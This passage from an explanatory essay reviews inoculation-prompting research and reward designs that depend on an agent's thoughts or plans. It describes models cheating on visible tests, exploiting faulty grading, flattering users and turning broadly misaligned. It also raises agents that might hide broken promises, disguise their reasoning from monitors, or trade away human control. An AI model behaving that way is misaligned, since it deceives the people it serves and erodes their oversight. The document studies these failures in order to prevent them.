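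They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted trait before training, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model during training.

| Training task | Unwanted trait in the answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (Mixtral) | Cheating on the visible test | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for any review that mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
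| Checking a user's maths | Telling users they are right | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Insults | 0.69 |

Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. On the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### Why does the instruction help?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In supervised training, the push towards a word is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would start an answer in Spanish one time in a thousand, the push is 0.999. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the push is 0.05, about 20 times smaller.

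One of their tests supports this explanation. They first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though it doesn't mention the language. But a second name, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.

The results for Qwen 2 are harder to explain this way. Wichers and colleagues found that none of their instructions made that model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating by an amount too small to show up in the answers. Or the model may have learned during training to cheat only when it was asked to.

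Someone who thinks framing is notation can use that second possibility to argue that the experiments don't show two equivalent goals generalising differently. The instruction is part of the model's input, so the two models were trained on different data. Both were trained on Spanish answers, but only one was given prompts that asked for Spanish. A history-based reward could score these cases differently.

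They do show that the meaning of the wording matters. Any added sentence makes the training prompts different from the test prompts, but unrelated sentences gave little or no protection. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention faulty code, and it had no effect on emergent misalignment. The model's existing knowledge of what a sentence means affects what it learns from the answers that follow.

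Azarbal and colleagues' experiment with honest solutions fits the same pattern in reverse, since removing an instruction to cheat led to more cheating. Tan and colleagues connect their results to an earlier finding that training on insecure code causes less emergent misalignment when the user gives an educational reason for requesting it. That finding is only indirect evidence about Alice's written principle, which gives a reason for good behaviour rather than for insecure code.

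Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know about the unwanted trait in advance. Wichers and colleagues found early signs that its protection weakens as training goes on, and the method made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models with other prompts. Both groups used only supervised training, although Azarbal and colleagues have reported that a related method reduces the exploitation of faulty grading in reinforcement learning.

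The method also depends on the model behaving badly when instructed to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour in its emergent misalignment tests, perhaps because the original models refuse harmful requests. The researchers generated ten new versions of one instruction and kept the best, which asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". If inoculation is stronger when a model more readily misbehaves on request, better safety training may make the method harder to use.

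### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Alice can't penalise a broken promise she never finds out about. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on building safer reinforcement learning agents, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. With such a reward, a penalty for breaking promises is hard to distinguish from a penalty for getting caught. If a robot sometimes gains by breaking a promise unnoticed, it will learn that doing so is fine.

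The essay proposes letting the reward also depend on what the agent is thinking, with human compassion and pride as models. People can feel bad about hurting a friend who will never know, and the bad feeling acts as a negative reward. A history-based reward could depend on the agent's thoughts only if the history contained its internal states, so the proposal changes what counts as history.

The essay uses the example of a spider to explain how such a reward might work. Evolution could build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If a learned predictor picks up the features present when a spider is visible, the thought of the hidden spider can trigger the same negative reward. But if the predictor kept learning while no spider was in view, it would learn that nothing bad followed and stop responding. So it should update only when the detector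 can provide a signal to check it against. Similarly, a robot could learn what it is like to let someone down while people are there to react, and stop updating that judgement when they are absent.

The essay itself raises the main objection, which is that no one knows when to stop the updates. If the agent's desires keep adjusting to the reward, it may learn to exploit every error in the reward. If the desires stop adjusting, they depend on what the agent happened to experience first and may extend to new cases in unintended ways. An AI system could, for example, end up compassionate towards other AI systems and indifferent to people. A reward on thoughts could also teach a system to disguise them, as a penalty on written reasoning could.

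### Judging the plan as well as the result

*Reward Function Design* also describes an agent with desires about both how it acts and how things end up. In its example, a system that makes paperclips considers whole plans and scores each one on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then chooses a plan that does well on both.

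The second idea depends on what happens along the way, so it isn't a ranking of final states. A plan that takes power from people and gives it back later could end in the same state as a plan that never took it. In the coffee example, if the goal is only a final state, such as Ann trusting the robot at the end of the day, the robot might achieve it by hiding a broken promise. Requiring the robot to deal honestly with Ann all day rules that out.

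If the system averages the two scores, enough paperclips could outweigh a loss of human control. A strict limit would prevent this, but might rule out any plan with even a slight risk to human control. A more basic difficulty is how to give the system the idea of human control at all. In the comments on the essay, its author points out that descriptions of an agent's motives are usually in ordinary language, while a reward function has to be code that runs. Somebody would have to find out which parts of a learned model of the world correspond to "human" and "in control", and whether they still do when the system considers a plan unlike any in its training.
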